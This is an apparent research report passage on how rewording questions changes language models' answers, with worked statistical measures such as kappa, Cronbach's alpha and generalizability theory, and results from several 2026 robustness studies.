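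The models were often checking whether X was true, which is a different task. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check facts instead lowered it to 37%. The mistake is understandable because people rarely need to ask what they themselves believe, so a listener might well assume they want to know whether they are right.

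All 18 versions meet the loosest criterion for sameness because the correct answer never changes. They don't meet the next criterion, because doubting a claim is not the same as believing it. The gaps in the table are therefore not flip rates as used elsewhere in this report, but they show that a seemingly minor word can change the task a model carries out.

### People are sensitive to wording too

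The classic example from survey research is an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941. When Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When a similar group was asked whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. Forbidding something and not allowing it amount to the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

Those were opinions, which have no correct answer, but wording can also affect people's answers about facts. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was roughly 40 miles an hour when the question used the words "smashed into" but about 32 when it used "contacted." The students seem to have taken the verb as a hint about how violent the collision was.

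It is reasonable to demand the same answer to two wordings only when the difference between them carries no information about what happened or what the person wants to know. Whether a question says "die" or "pass away" has no bearing on which city Anne Redpath died in, so an ideal source would name the same city either way. Faghih and colleagues also argue on grounds of fairness that a model sensitive to phrasing may serve some people worse, because people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, culture or command of the language.

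The human experiments don't show whether people answer more consistently than models. Rugg compared different groups, so his figures show a shift in the average but not how many individuals would have changed their answers with the wording. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sets of paraphrases, and prevent the people from remembering their earlier answers.

### Paraphrases written by models

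Language models wrote most of the paraphrases in these studies, which may make the tests easier than real use. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal narratives. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, fell by 23% for GPT-5.4, 9% for Claude Sonnet and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The literature review in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) likewise describes model-written text as less varied in vocabulary than human writing. Short questions may behave differently from narratives, but Romanou and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results. They found that paraphrases did most models little harm compared with typos, and suggest that either the models cope well with paraphrases or the paraphrasing had put the questions into language that models process easily.

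The choice of paraphraser can change the result considerably. In *Hallucination-R1*, Qwen3-8B answered factual questions from SimpleQuestions in paraphrases written by four models, including itself. It got every wording right for 10.8% of the questions when it had written the paraphrases, and for 5.7% to 6.3% when one of the other three models had. Familiar language may have helped it with its own paraphrases, but Qwen3-8B also tends to write near-copies of the original question, which are an easier test whichever model writes them.

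Differences between paraphrasers can also come from how rejected paraphrases are counted. In another test in the same paper, one paraphrase per question by DeepSeek-V3 turned 51% of a model's correct answers wrong, compared with 30% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. But 98% of DeepSeek's paraphrases passed the check for equal meaning and only 65% of Qwen's did, and the test counted a rejected paraphrase as if the answer had stayed correct. Dividing by the pass rates gives about 52% and 47%, so most of the difference disappears.

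Unguided paraphrases also miss some of the ways people write. Chataigner and colleagues sorted such paraphrases by type and found that most were formal rewrites or synonym substitutions. This can hide effects that run in opposite directions. On the general-facts part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 2.4% higher with unguided paraphrases than with the original wording, but 4.4% lower with formal ones. Automatic filters can narrow the range of wordings further. The study's check for natural-sounding text worked badly on African American English, possibly because the model behind it was biased against features of the dialect.

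Research on simulated users, which are language models that play a customer in a conversation, points to similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and gave more information at the start. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were a particularly poor substitute for speakers of African American and Indian English. The simulated users also made the tested systems look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones.

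Faghih and colleagues describe their figures as a conservative lower bound on instability in real use, because real users vary their wording more than the paraphraser does. This argument is plausible for weaker models, whose results hardly changed under the stricter filter. It is less convincing for the most stable models, because the few bad paraphrases that remain raise the measured instability.

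## Which numbers express the instability?

Grading a model's answer to each wording of each question produces a grid of results. The invented grid below covers one model and six questions, each in four wordings. A 1 is a correct answer, a 0 is an incorrect one, and wording A is the original.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
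| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Share correct | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The same 24 grades can make the model look steady or erratic, depending on how a tester summarises them.

### Counting questions and answers

The simplest measures are shares:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions right in wording A | 4 of 6 = 0.67 |
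| Mean accuracy | Right answers among all answers | 14 of 24 = 0.58 |
| Strict accuracy | Questions right in all four wordings | 2 of 6 = 0.33 |
| Any-wording accuracy | Questions right in at least one wording | 5 of 6 = 0.83 |
| Mixed sets | Questions with both right and wrong answers | 3 of 6 = 0.50 |

A standard benchmark reports only original accuracy. Here it is higher than mean accuracy because wording A is one of the two easier wordings. Strict and any-wording accuracy also depend on how many wordings the tester tries, since a fifth wording could only lower strict accuracy and raise any-wording accuracy. The gap between them equals the share of mixed sets, because a question the model gets right in only some wordings counts towards any-wording accuracy but not strict accuracy.

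Rates of change are harder to compare between papers because researchers count changes in several ways. Faghih and colleagues take a majority vote among the answers to each question. In the grid, a vote among wordings B, C and D makes questions 1 to 3 right and questions 4 to 6 wrong. This differs from the grade in wording A only for question 4, so the mismatch rate is 0.17. Half the questions are mixed, but the vote discards the single failure on question 3 and the single success on question 5.

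Flip rates are calculated separately for the questions the model first got right and those it first got wrong, and they are hard to interpret without a definition of a flip. In the grid, the vote changes one of the four right answers to wrong, a rate of 0.25, and neither of the two wrong answers to right. If one failure in any paraphrase counts as a flip, question 3 counts too and the rate for right answers doubles to 0.50.

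The number of grades also matters. Faghih and colleagues treat "not attempted" as a third grade, alongside right and wrong, and count a paraphrase set as inconsistent if it contains more than one grade. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B got only 1.1% of its SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, yet 47% of its paraphrase sets were inconsistent. Most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. This is still instability, but reading the 47% as changes between right and wrong answers would be a serious mistake.

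Grades can also hide changes. Question 6 in the grid looks perfectly stable, but its four wrong answers might name four different cities. For mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues therefore repeat some of their calculations with every different wrong number as a category of its own. They use three measures of spread that work with any number of categories. If $P_l$ is the share of a question's wordings that receive label $l$, and $k$ is the number of wordings, the measures are:

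- mode share, $\max_l P_l$, the share of wordings with the most frequent label;
- pairwise mismatch, $1-\sum_l P_l^2$, the chance that two wordings drawn at random have different labels;
- normalized entropy, $-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_l P_l \log P_l$, which is 0 when all labels agree and grows as they spread out.

For question 3, the mode share is 0.75 and the pairwise mismatch is 0.38. Averaged over the grid, they are 0.83 and 0.21. The mismatch formula includes pairs of a wording with itself, which never disagree. Excluding these pairs raises the average mismatch to 0.28.

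### Splitting the variance

Grades vary for two reasons: some questions are harder for the model than others, and some wordings of the same question go better than others. Romanou and colleagues separate the two in Brittlebench with a standard result from probability theory, the law of total variance. Writing $Y$ for a grade, $q$ for the question and $w$ for the wording, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}_w[Y\mid q]\big)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(Y\mid q)\big]}_{\text{within questions}}$$

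The first part is the variance of the questions' average grades, and the second is the average variance among the wordings of one question. For the grid, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance of a set of 0s and 1s is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of 1s. For all 24 grades together it is $0.583 \times 0.417 = 0.243$.
2. The six shares in the right-hand column have a variance of 0.139. This is the part between questions.
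3. The variance within a question is again $p(1-p)$. It is 0 for questions 1, 2 and 6, 0.1875 for questions 3 and 5, and 0.25 for question 4. The average is 0.104, which is the part within questions.
4. The two parts add up to the total, and $0.104/0.243$ is 43%.

Wording thus accounts for 43% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues use this share as their brittleness score. To score a model on several benchmarks, they add up the within-question variances, add up the total variances, and then divide the first sum by the second.

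The 43% is wording's share of the total variance. It does not mean that rewording changes 43% of the answers or lowers the model's score by 43 points. Because it is a ratio, it can rise even when instability does not. Suppose the model learns the answer to question 6 and now gets it right in every wording. Questions 3, 4 and 5 are as unstable as before, and the variance within questions is still 0.104. But the total variance falls to 0.188, so wording now accounts for 56% of it, which makes the model look more brittle.

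Romanou and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their results, where perturbations accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They think many models have become about equally competent on these benchmarks, which leaves robustness to wording as the main difference between them.

### Agreement between wordings

Researchers who have several people classify the same items often report Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) treats five runs of the same language model as the raters, and different wordings of a question can be treated the same way.

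With four wordings, each question has six pairs of grades. All six agree for questions 1, 2 and 6, three agree for questions 3 and 5, and two agree for question 4. That makes 26 of 36 pairs, or 0.722. If someone shuffled all 24 grades at random, two of them would agree with a probability of about $0.583^2+0.417^2=0.514$. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

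$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.722-0.514}{1-0.514}=0.43$$

It is a coincidence that this matches the 43% from the variance split. The two move in opposite directions, because for right-or-wrong grades and $k$ wordings per question

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\times(\text{share of variance within questions})$$

When the model learns the answer to question 6, the wording share rises to 56% and kappa falls from 0.43 to 0.26. A paper that reports both the wording share and kappa therefore gives readers the same information twice.

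### The reliability of an average and of one wording

Cronbach's alpha comes from psychological testing, where it shows how consistently the items of a questionnaire rank the people who answer it. To use it here, treat the six questions as the people and the four wordings as the questionnaire. Alpha then estimates how reliably the average over all four wordings separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives the usual formula:

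$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the grades in column $j$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the row totals. The four column variances are 0.222, 0.250, 0.222 and 0.250, which add up to 0.944. The row totals are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their variance is 2.222. So

$$\alpha=\frac{4}{3}\left(1-\frac{0.944}{2.222}\right)=0.77$$

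For right-or-wrong grades, alpha also goes by the name KR-20, after a formula by Kuder and Richardson.

By a common rule of thumb, 0.77 is acceptable. But it describes an average over four wordings, and a standard benchmark uses one. The Spearman-Brown formula converts between the two. If one wording has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ comparable wordings has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \rho_1=\frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\rho_k}$$

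With $\rho_4=0.767$, the reliability of a single wording is $0.767/(4-2.3)=0.45$, and eight wordings would raise it to 0.87. The gap between 0.77 and 0.45 arises because averaging over four wordings reduces the random effect of each one, not because the model behaves differently.

Kappa is close to 0.45 because both statistics describe single wordings. They differ slightly because kappa counts a wording that is harder than the others for every question as disagreement, and because the two statistics handle small samples differently.

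The 0.45 is also an intraclass correlation (ICC), one of a family of coefficients that measure how closely several measurements of the same thing resemble each other. These coefficients differ in two ways that matter here, and one is whether they describe a single measurement or an average. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports an ICC of only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single human rater of model-written interpretations, but acceptable reliability for the averaged ratings.

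The other is whether a uniform shift counts as an error. It does not in ICC(3,1), the version that gives 0.45 for the grid, but it does in ICC(2,1), which *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses to compare ten runs of an identical prompt for each of 340 survey respondents. On one item, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97. The paper points out that these figures measure consistency between runs, not agreement with the respondents' actual answers. Likewise, none of the coefficients so far measures how many of a model's answers are true.

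Alpha has a further weakness when the wordings are ordinary paraphrases, because it treats each column as the same condition in every row. That makes sense if column B is a particular prompt template or the formal version of each question. But if B is just whichever paraphrase came second, the order of the grades within a row is arbitrary and shouldn't affect the result. Yet moving all the 1s in each row of the grid to the left raises alpha from 0.77 to 0.83. Kappa and the variance split stay the same, so they are safer for paraphrases that belong to individual questions.

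### Generalizability theory

Kappa and alpha each give a single figure for consistency, without separating the sources of error. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to separate them. The theory has two phases, according to *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who record signals such as brain activity and heart rate. A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different test design would be.

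The tester first has to make three choices:

- The **object of measurement** is whatever the scores should tell apart. In the grid it is the question.
- The **facets** are the conditions that could have been different, such as the wording, the grader or the run.
- Each facet is **random** or **fixed**. A random facet is a sample from a larger range of acceptable conditions, and the tester wants conclusions about the whole range. A fixed facet includes every condition the tester cares about.

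Wording is normally treated as random, because any four paraphrases are of interest only as a sample of the acceptable wordings. A question's universe score is the average score it would have over all acceptable conditions. Rocha and colleagues stress that reliability always depends on which conditions count as acceptable, so a test has no single reliability.

For the grid, the model of a grade is

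$$X_{qw}=\mu+\nu_q+\nu_w+\nu_{qw,e}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_q$ is how easy the question is, $\nu_w$ is how easy the wording is in general, and $\nu_{qw,e}$ is everything else. This last term includes the effect of a particular wording on a particular question, along with pure chance. The variance of each term is a variance component. A standard analysis of variance puts them at 0.128 for questions and 0.156 for the last term. The estimate for wordings is slightly negative, at −0.017. A real variance can't be negative, but an estimate from so few wordings and questions can be, and the usual remedy is to set it to zero.

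The component for questions is smaller than the 0.139 in the variance split because that figure comes from averages over only four wordings. Some of the variation between those averages is due to chance differences between wordings, and the analysis of variance subtracts an estimate of it.

With $n_w$ wordings per question, the components give two coefficients:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{qw,e}^2}{n_w}}\qquad\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\dfrac{\sigma_{qw,e}^2}{n_w}}$$

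The generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ is for ranking. If wording B makes every question equally harder, the order of the questions stays the same, so $\sigma_w^2$ doesn't lower $E\rho^2$. The dependability coefficient $\Phi$ is for absolute decisions, such as whether a score passes a fixed mark, and a harder wording can change those. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* gives the example of admitting children to a special programme based on a creativity score. The paper also explains that $\Phi$ can never be higher than $E\rho^2$, because its error term contains everything in the error term of $E\rho^2$ and more. In the grid, $\sigma_w^2$ is zero, so both coefficients equal 0.77. For such a design, $E\rho^2$ equals Cronbach's alpha.

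Kishore works through a larger example with simulated data. Three models rate 120 requests written by learners of English, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The usual check looks reassuring. For a typical combination of model and instructions, the five runs agree with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 (another measure of agreement beyond chance, not to be confused with Cronbach's). But those runs share one model and one version of the instructions, so they can't reveal the errors that either of them causes. A decision study that includes those errors gives much lower figures:

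| Design | Ratings per request | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one model, one run | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| One version, one model, five runs | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Four versions, one model, one run | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Two versions, two models, one run | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Four versions, three models, one run | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Repeating runs is the least efficient way to spend money in this example, because disagreement between the models over particular requests is the largest source of error. The proportions come from values that Kishore chose for the simulation, so they are not evidence about real models. Treating the three models as fixed rather than random, so that the score describes only how these three models rate, raises $E\rho^2$ for the last design from 0.93 to 0.98. The increase comes from narrowing the claim, not from better ratings.

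The best design also depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the components from the grid held for a much larger pool of questions, and the tester could afford 600 answers. The error variance of the model's mean accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_{qw,e}^2}{n_q n_w}$$

Using more questions gives a better estimate of overall accuracy than using more wordings. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 600 questions in one wording each, and 3.3 points with 150 questions in four wordings each. But four wordings are better for finding out which facts the model reliably gets right, because one wording separates the questions with a reliability of only 0.45. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses decision studies of this kind to divide a testing budget between questions,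 prompts and graders.

### Telling questions apart and ranking models

Most people read a benchmark to find out which model is better. The coefficients for the grid can't show this because they all come from one model. A tester also can't infer the reliability of comparisons between models from reliability within one model, or vice versa, as two invented cases show.

Suppose several models take a 1,000-question test, and they all get the same 500 questions right in every wording and the other 500 wrong in every wording. The test distinguishes the questions perfectly, with a reliability of 1 for each model, but it can't rank the models because they all score 50%.

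Three hypothetical models have a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of answering correctly, whatever the question or wording. No question is harder than any other, so the reliability for telling questions apart is zero. Yet if each model answers 1,000 questions, each in one wording, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 points. The models are ten points apart, so the test will almost certainly rank them correctly. Its generalizability coefficient for ranking models is about 0.98.

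To calculate that coefficient, the tester makes the model the object of measurement. If all the models answer the same questions in the same wordings, it is

$$E\rho^2_{\text{models}}=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mq}^2}{n_q}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{n_w}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mqw,e}^2}{n_q n_w}}$$

The formula no longer includes question difficulty, because a hard question is hard for every model. Error comes only from effects that favour one model over another: questions that happen to suit it ($\sigma_{mq}^2$), wordings that happen to suit it ($\sigma_{mw}^2$), and combinations of the two.

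Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies this arrangement to benchmarks graded by models, with graders in place of wordings. He notes that treating the single item as the object of measurement, as some earlier work did, assesses the quality of the grading, not the benchmark's ability to compare models. He also points out that because one term doesn't contain $n_q$, adding questions can't reduce the error from a single grader's bias towards particular models.

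The same algebra applies to a prompt template used for every question. If the template suits Model X better than Model Y, testing more questions with that template will not remove the advantage. Paraphrases of individual questions are less of a problem for ranking, because a paraphrase that happens to suit Model X affects only one question, and such effects tend to cancel out over many questions.

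Sometimes the aim is to compare the models' profiles and not their overall scores, for example to find out which topics each one knows best. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does this for preferences, measuring how models rank a set of outcomes with several different instruments. Its main figure is the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{instrument}\times\text{outcome}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{outcome}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{instrument}\times\text{outcome}}}$$

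A value near 1 means that the result describes a model paired with an instrument, not the model alone. If wordings are the instruments and questions are the outcomes, the same ratio would show how much of a model's apparent pattern of knowledge changes with phrasing. A composite of several scores, such as an overall safety rating, needs another version of the coefficient.

### When the coefficients mislead

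All reliability coefficients compare the differences of interest with the error, so they fall when the differences shrink, even if the error shrinks too. This is a serious problem for models that get almost everything right. Take a model that answers 100 questions in four wordings each. It gets 92 questions right in every wording and fails on each of the other eight in just one wording, with two failures in each column:

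| | Six-question grid | Nearly perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Strict accuracy | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Pairs of wordings that agree | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Variance within questions | 43% | 77% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.77 | −0.09 |

The nearly perfect model is far more dependable, but it scores lower on every coefficient. The lower scores correctly reflect that its few failures are scattered, so the questions it fails under one wording don't help predict which it will fail under another. But anyone who used kappa to measure steadiness would choose the wrong model.

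This problem has come up in real studies. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models' answers with an earlier study of people, had to drop Cronbach's alpha because some models gave almost the same answer every time. One replacement was Fleiss' kappa, but the table shows that kappa can fail in the same way when answers are graded right or wrong. Romanou and colleagues had this problem too, because nearly all their paraphrases received one of the top two ratings. They added some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to anchor the lower end of the scale and check that annotators used it consistently. They reported a weighted kappa of 0.78, but adding easy contrasts also tends to raise such coefficients.

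Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how strong this effect can be. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against lists of ten points each, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The model got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, and KR-20 was 0.52. KR-20 was also 0.52 for the correct verdicts, so it mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. When he doubled the error rate from 10% to 20% and also made the answers more varied, KR-20 barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46.

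Zhu proposes calculating every coefficient a second time on error-free grades and reporting the two values side by side. He also warns against reading a coefficient as a probability of being right. For the model's verdicts, a version of the dependability coefficient for pass marks was between 0.52 and 0.74, while the model's pass-or-fail decisions were correct in 90% to 96% of cases.

The same thing happens to rankings when the models are similar. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten of the strongest current models, differences between them made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of test prompts. Rocha and colleagues describe a similar pattern in psychology, called the "reliability paradox", in which a task that produces the same strong effect in everyone demonstrates that effect well but is poor for telling people apart.

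A measure in the original units avoids the problem. Anand uses the smallest difference between two systems that the test can reliably detect. This is roughly $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the sum of the error terms in the formula for ranking models. For the three invented models, it is about 4.3 points. It doesn't depend on how far apart the models are, and a reader can compare it directly with a gap on a leaderboard.

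It is also easier to estimate. A variance estimated from a few cases is very uncertain. In Kishore's simulation, the variance component for differences in severity between the three models was 0.077 (95% interval 0.020 to 4.136), and the component for the four versions of the instructions was 0.053 (0.016 to 0.996). Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings. A tester can add wordings with little effort but can't invent more models. Even with 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each), Anand's interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself, while the interval for the smallest detectable difference extended only about 7% either side of the estimate.

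In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that many were modified copies or mergers of a few base models. Treating these related models as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

Finally, a tester who runs each wording only once can't tell random variation between runs from an effect of wording. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in every wording, so wording has no effect. With one run of each of four wordings, the model would still give a mix of right and wrong answers on 87.5% of such questions.

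Separating the two requires several runs of each wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends measuring the variation between runs directly, by changing the random seed and drawing a new answer. The variance then splits into three parts, which Romanou and colleagues derive in an appendix. With $r$ for the run, they are

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}_{w,r}[Y\mid q]\big)}_{\text{question}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}_r[Y\mid q,w])\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q,w}\big[\operatorname{Var}_r(Y\mid q,w)\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

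The researchers ran each wording only once because they assumed their models' answers would hardly vary between runs. Their brittleness scores therefore include any variation between runs, so the researchers describe the part due to wording as an upper bound.

Each repeated run also has to generate a new reply. Anand collected three judgments for every combination of system, prompt and grader, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments matched character for character. The service that relayed his requests had stored the first reply and kept returning it, which made the chance component appear to be zero.

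## How unstable are the answers of recent models?

Three studies from 2026 supply most of the figures on recent models. Faghih and colleagues had models answer factual and mathematical questions in free form. The newest models they tested on factual questions were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from April 2025. Romanou and colleagues ran Brittlebench mainly on multiple-choice questions, and their newest models were GPT-5 from August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Their newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. None of the figures below describes a model released after May 2026.

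### Free answers to factual questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, one older Qwen model and two small Llama models. They drew 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, and used greedy decoding throughout. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the 13 on factual questions when the models answered without reasoning first. Its results were:

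| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3% | 76.3% |
| Mean accuracy | 37.4% | 73.7% |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0% | 58.5% |
| Any-wording accuracy | 49.2% | 85.7% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Mixed sets | 29.7% | 21.0% |

Rewording seems to hardly matter if you look only at the first two rows, and the same is true for the other models. Across all 13, mean accuracy ranged from 2.4 points below original accuracy to 0.1 points above it on SimpleQA, and from 3.9 points below to 2.9 points above on TruthfulQA.

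The averages are steady because gains and losses cancel out. The SimpleQA results for GPT-4.1 cover 1,040 questions, about 398 of which the model answered correctly in the original wording. If each question takes its most common grade across the wordings, the published percentages imply that the model lost about 45 of those correct answers and gained about 46 on other questions, so its score rose by one question. Roughly 54 more questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. Together, these changes make up the 13.9% mismatch rate. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 lost about 18 correct answers and gained about 13.

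Qwen 3 1.7B, one of the smallest models, shows the same effect more clearly. On TruthfulQA, about 22 questions went from correct to incorrect and about 22 went from incorrect to correct, so its accuracy by majority vote equaled its original accuracy of 16.9%. Yet the grade changed for 23.1% of the questions, the highest mismatch rate on factual questions for any model that answered without reasoning first.

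The figures for mixed sets are less certain than the others. If GPT-4.1 was right in every wording for 58.5% of TruthfulQA questions and in at least one wording for 85.7%, then 27.2% must be mixed, but the figure in the table is 21.0%. Other figures in the same paper imply mixed shares of about 30% for TruthfulQA and 39% for SimpleQA, possibly because the lower figures leave out the original wording.

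The risk of losing a right answer varied greatly between models:

| Model | SimpleQA: original accuracy | SimpleQA: right answers lost | TruthfulQA: original accuracy | TruthfulQA: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 41.5% | 52.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.9% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 16.6% | 70.6% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 5.8% |
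| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 32.4% | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 32.6% | 65.2% | 10.7% |

An answer counts as lost here if it was correct in the original wording but "correct" was not the most common grade across the wordings. OpenAI's newer models lost a much smaller share of their correct answers than its older ones. The SimpleQA figures for Llama and Qwen are based on only about 40 correct answers each, so a difference of a few questions would change them noticeably.

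### Wrong answers and declined answers

On SimpleQA, much of the instability comes from models switching between giving a false answer and declining to answer. Qwen 3 1.7B's grade varied with the wording on 47% of the questions, and nearly all of these combined false answers with declined ones. The model was right in at least one wording for only 2.4% of the questions and in all wordings for 0.3%, so at most 2.1% of the questions can have combined right answers with other grades.

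A user who asks one of these questions gets either a falsehood or an admission of ignorance, depending on the phrasing. The admission is clearly better, so phrasing affects truthfulness here even though no right answer is lost.

Rewording also made some models decline more often. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of SimpleQA questions in the original wording and 63.6% on average across the wordings. Its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%, and its share of right answers from 19.8% to 17.4%. GPT-3.5 declined 54.4% in the original wording and 65.1% on average. When reworded, some of the questions that these two models had answered correctly were presumably declined rather than answered wrongly.

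A low mismatch rate can be just as misleading. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 2.6% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 96% of the questions, however they were worded. GPT-4.1-mini had a rate of 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1, but it was wrong on about 80% of the questions and rarely declined, so it mostly repeated its errors. GPT-4.1 was less stable partly because it had more right answers that could become wrong when a question was reworded.

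### Mathematics problems

On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, by contrast, each of the 13 models had a mean accuracy 3.3 to 6.4 points below its original accuracy. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its majority-vote accuracy was still 93.6%, and its mismatch rate was only 3.1%.

Faulty paraphrases could produce this pattern. A paraphrase that garbles a number would make almost any model fail, which would explain why strong and weak models lost similar amounts. Answers to the good paraphrases would outnumber these failures, which would explain why the majority vote hardly moved. In the check described earlier, human judgments differed from the automatic ones on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, so there may have been enough bad paraphrases to account for much of the drop.

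Grading answers only as right or wrong misses changes from one wrong number to another. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's answers to two randomly chosen wordings received different grades 16% of the time but were different numbers 24% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 8% and 10%. The gap between the two figures tends to be small when a model makes few errors, because it has few chances to replace one wrong number with another.

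### Typos, padding and other noise

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- word-level noise, such as typos, missing function words, split or merged words and stray spaces;
- padding, meaning five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text;
- added context, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase;
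- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote by changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or whatever it liked.

They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, MMLU and GPQA. The models could reason in writing but had to end with the letter of an option. The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, without any worked examples in the prompt:

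| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

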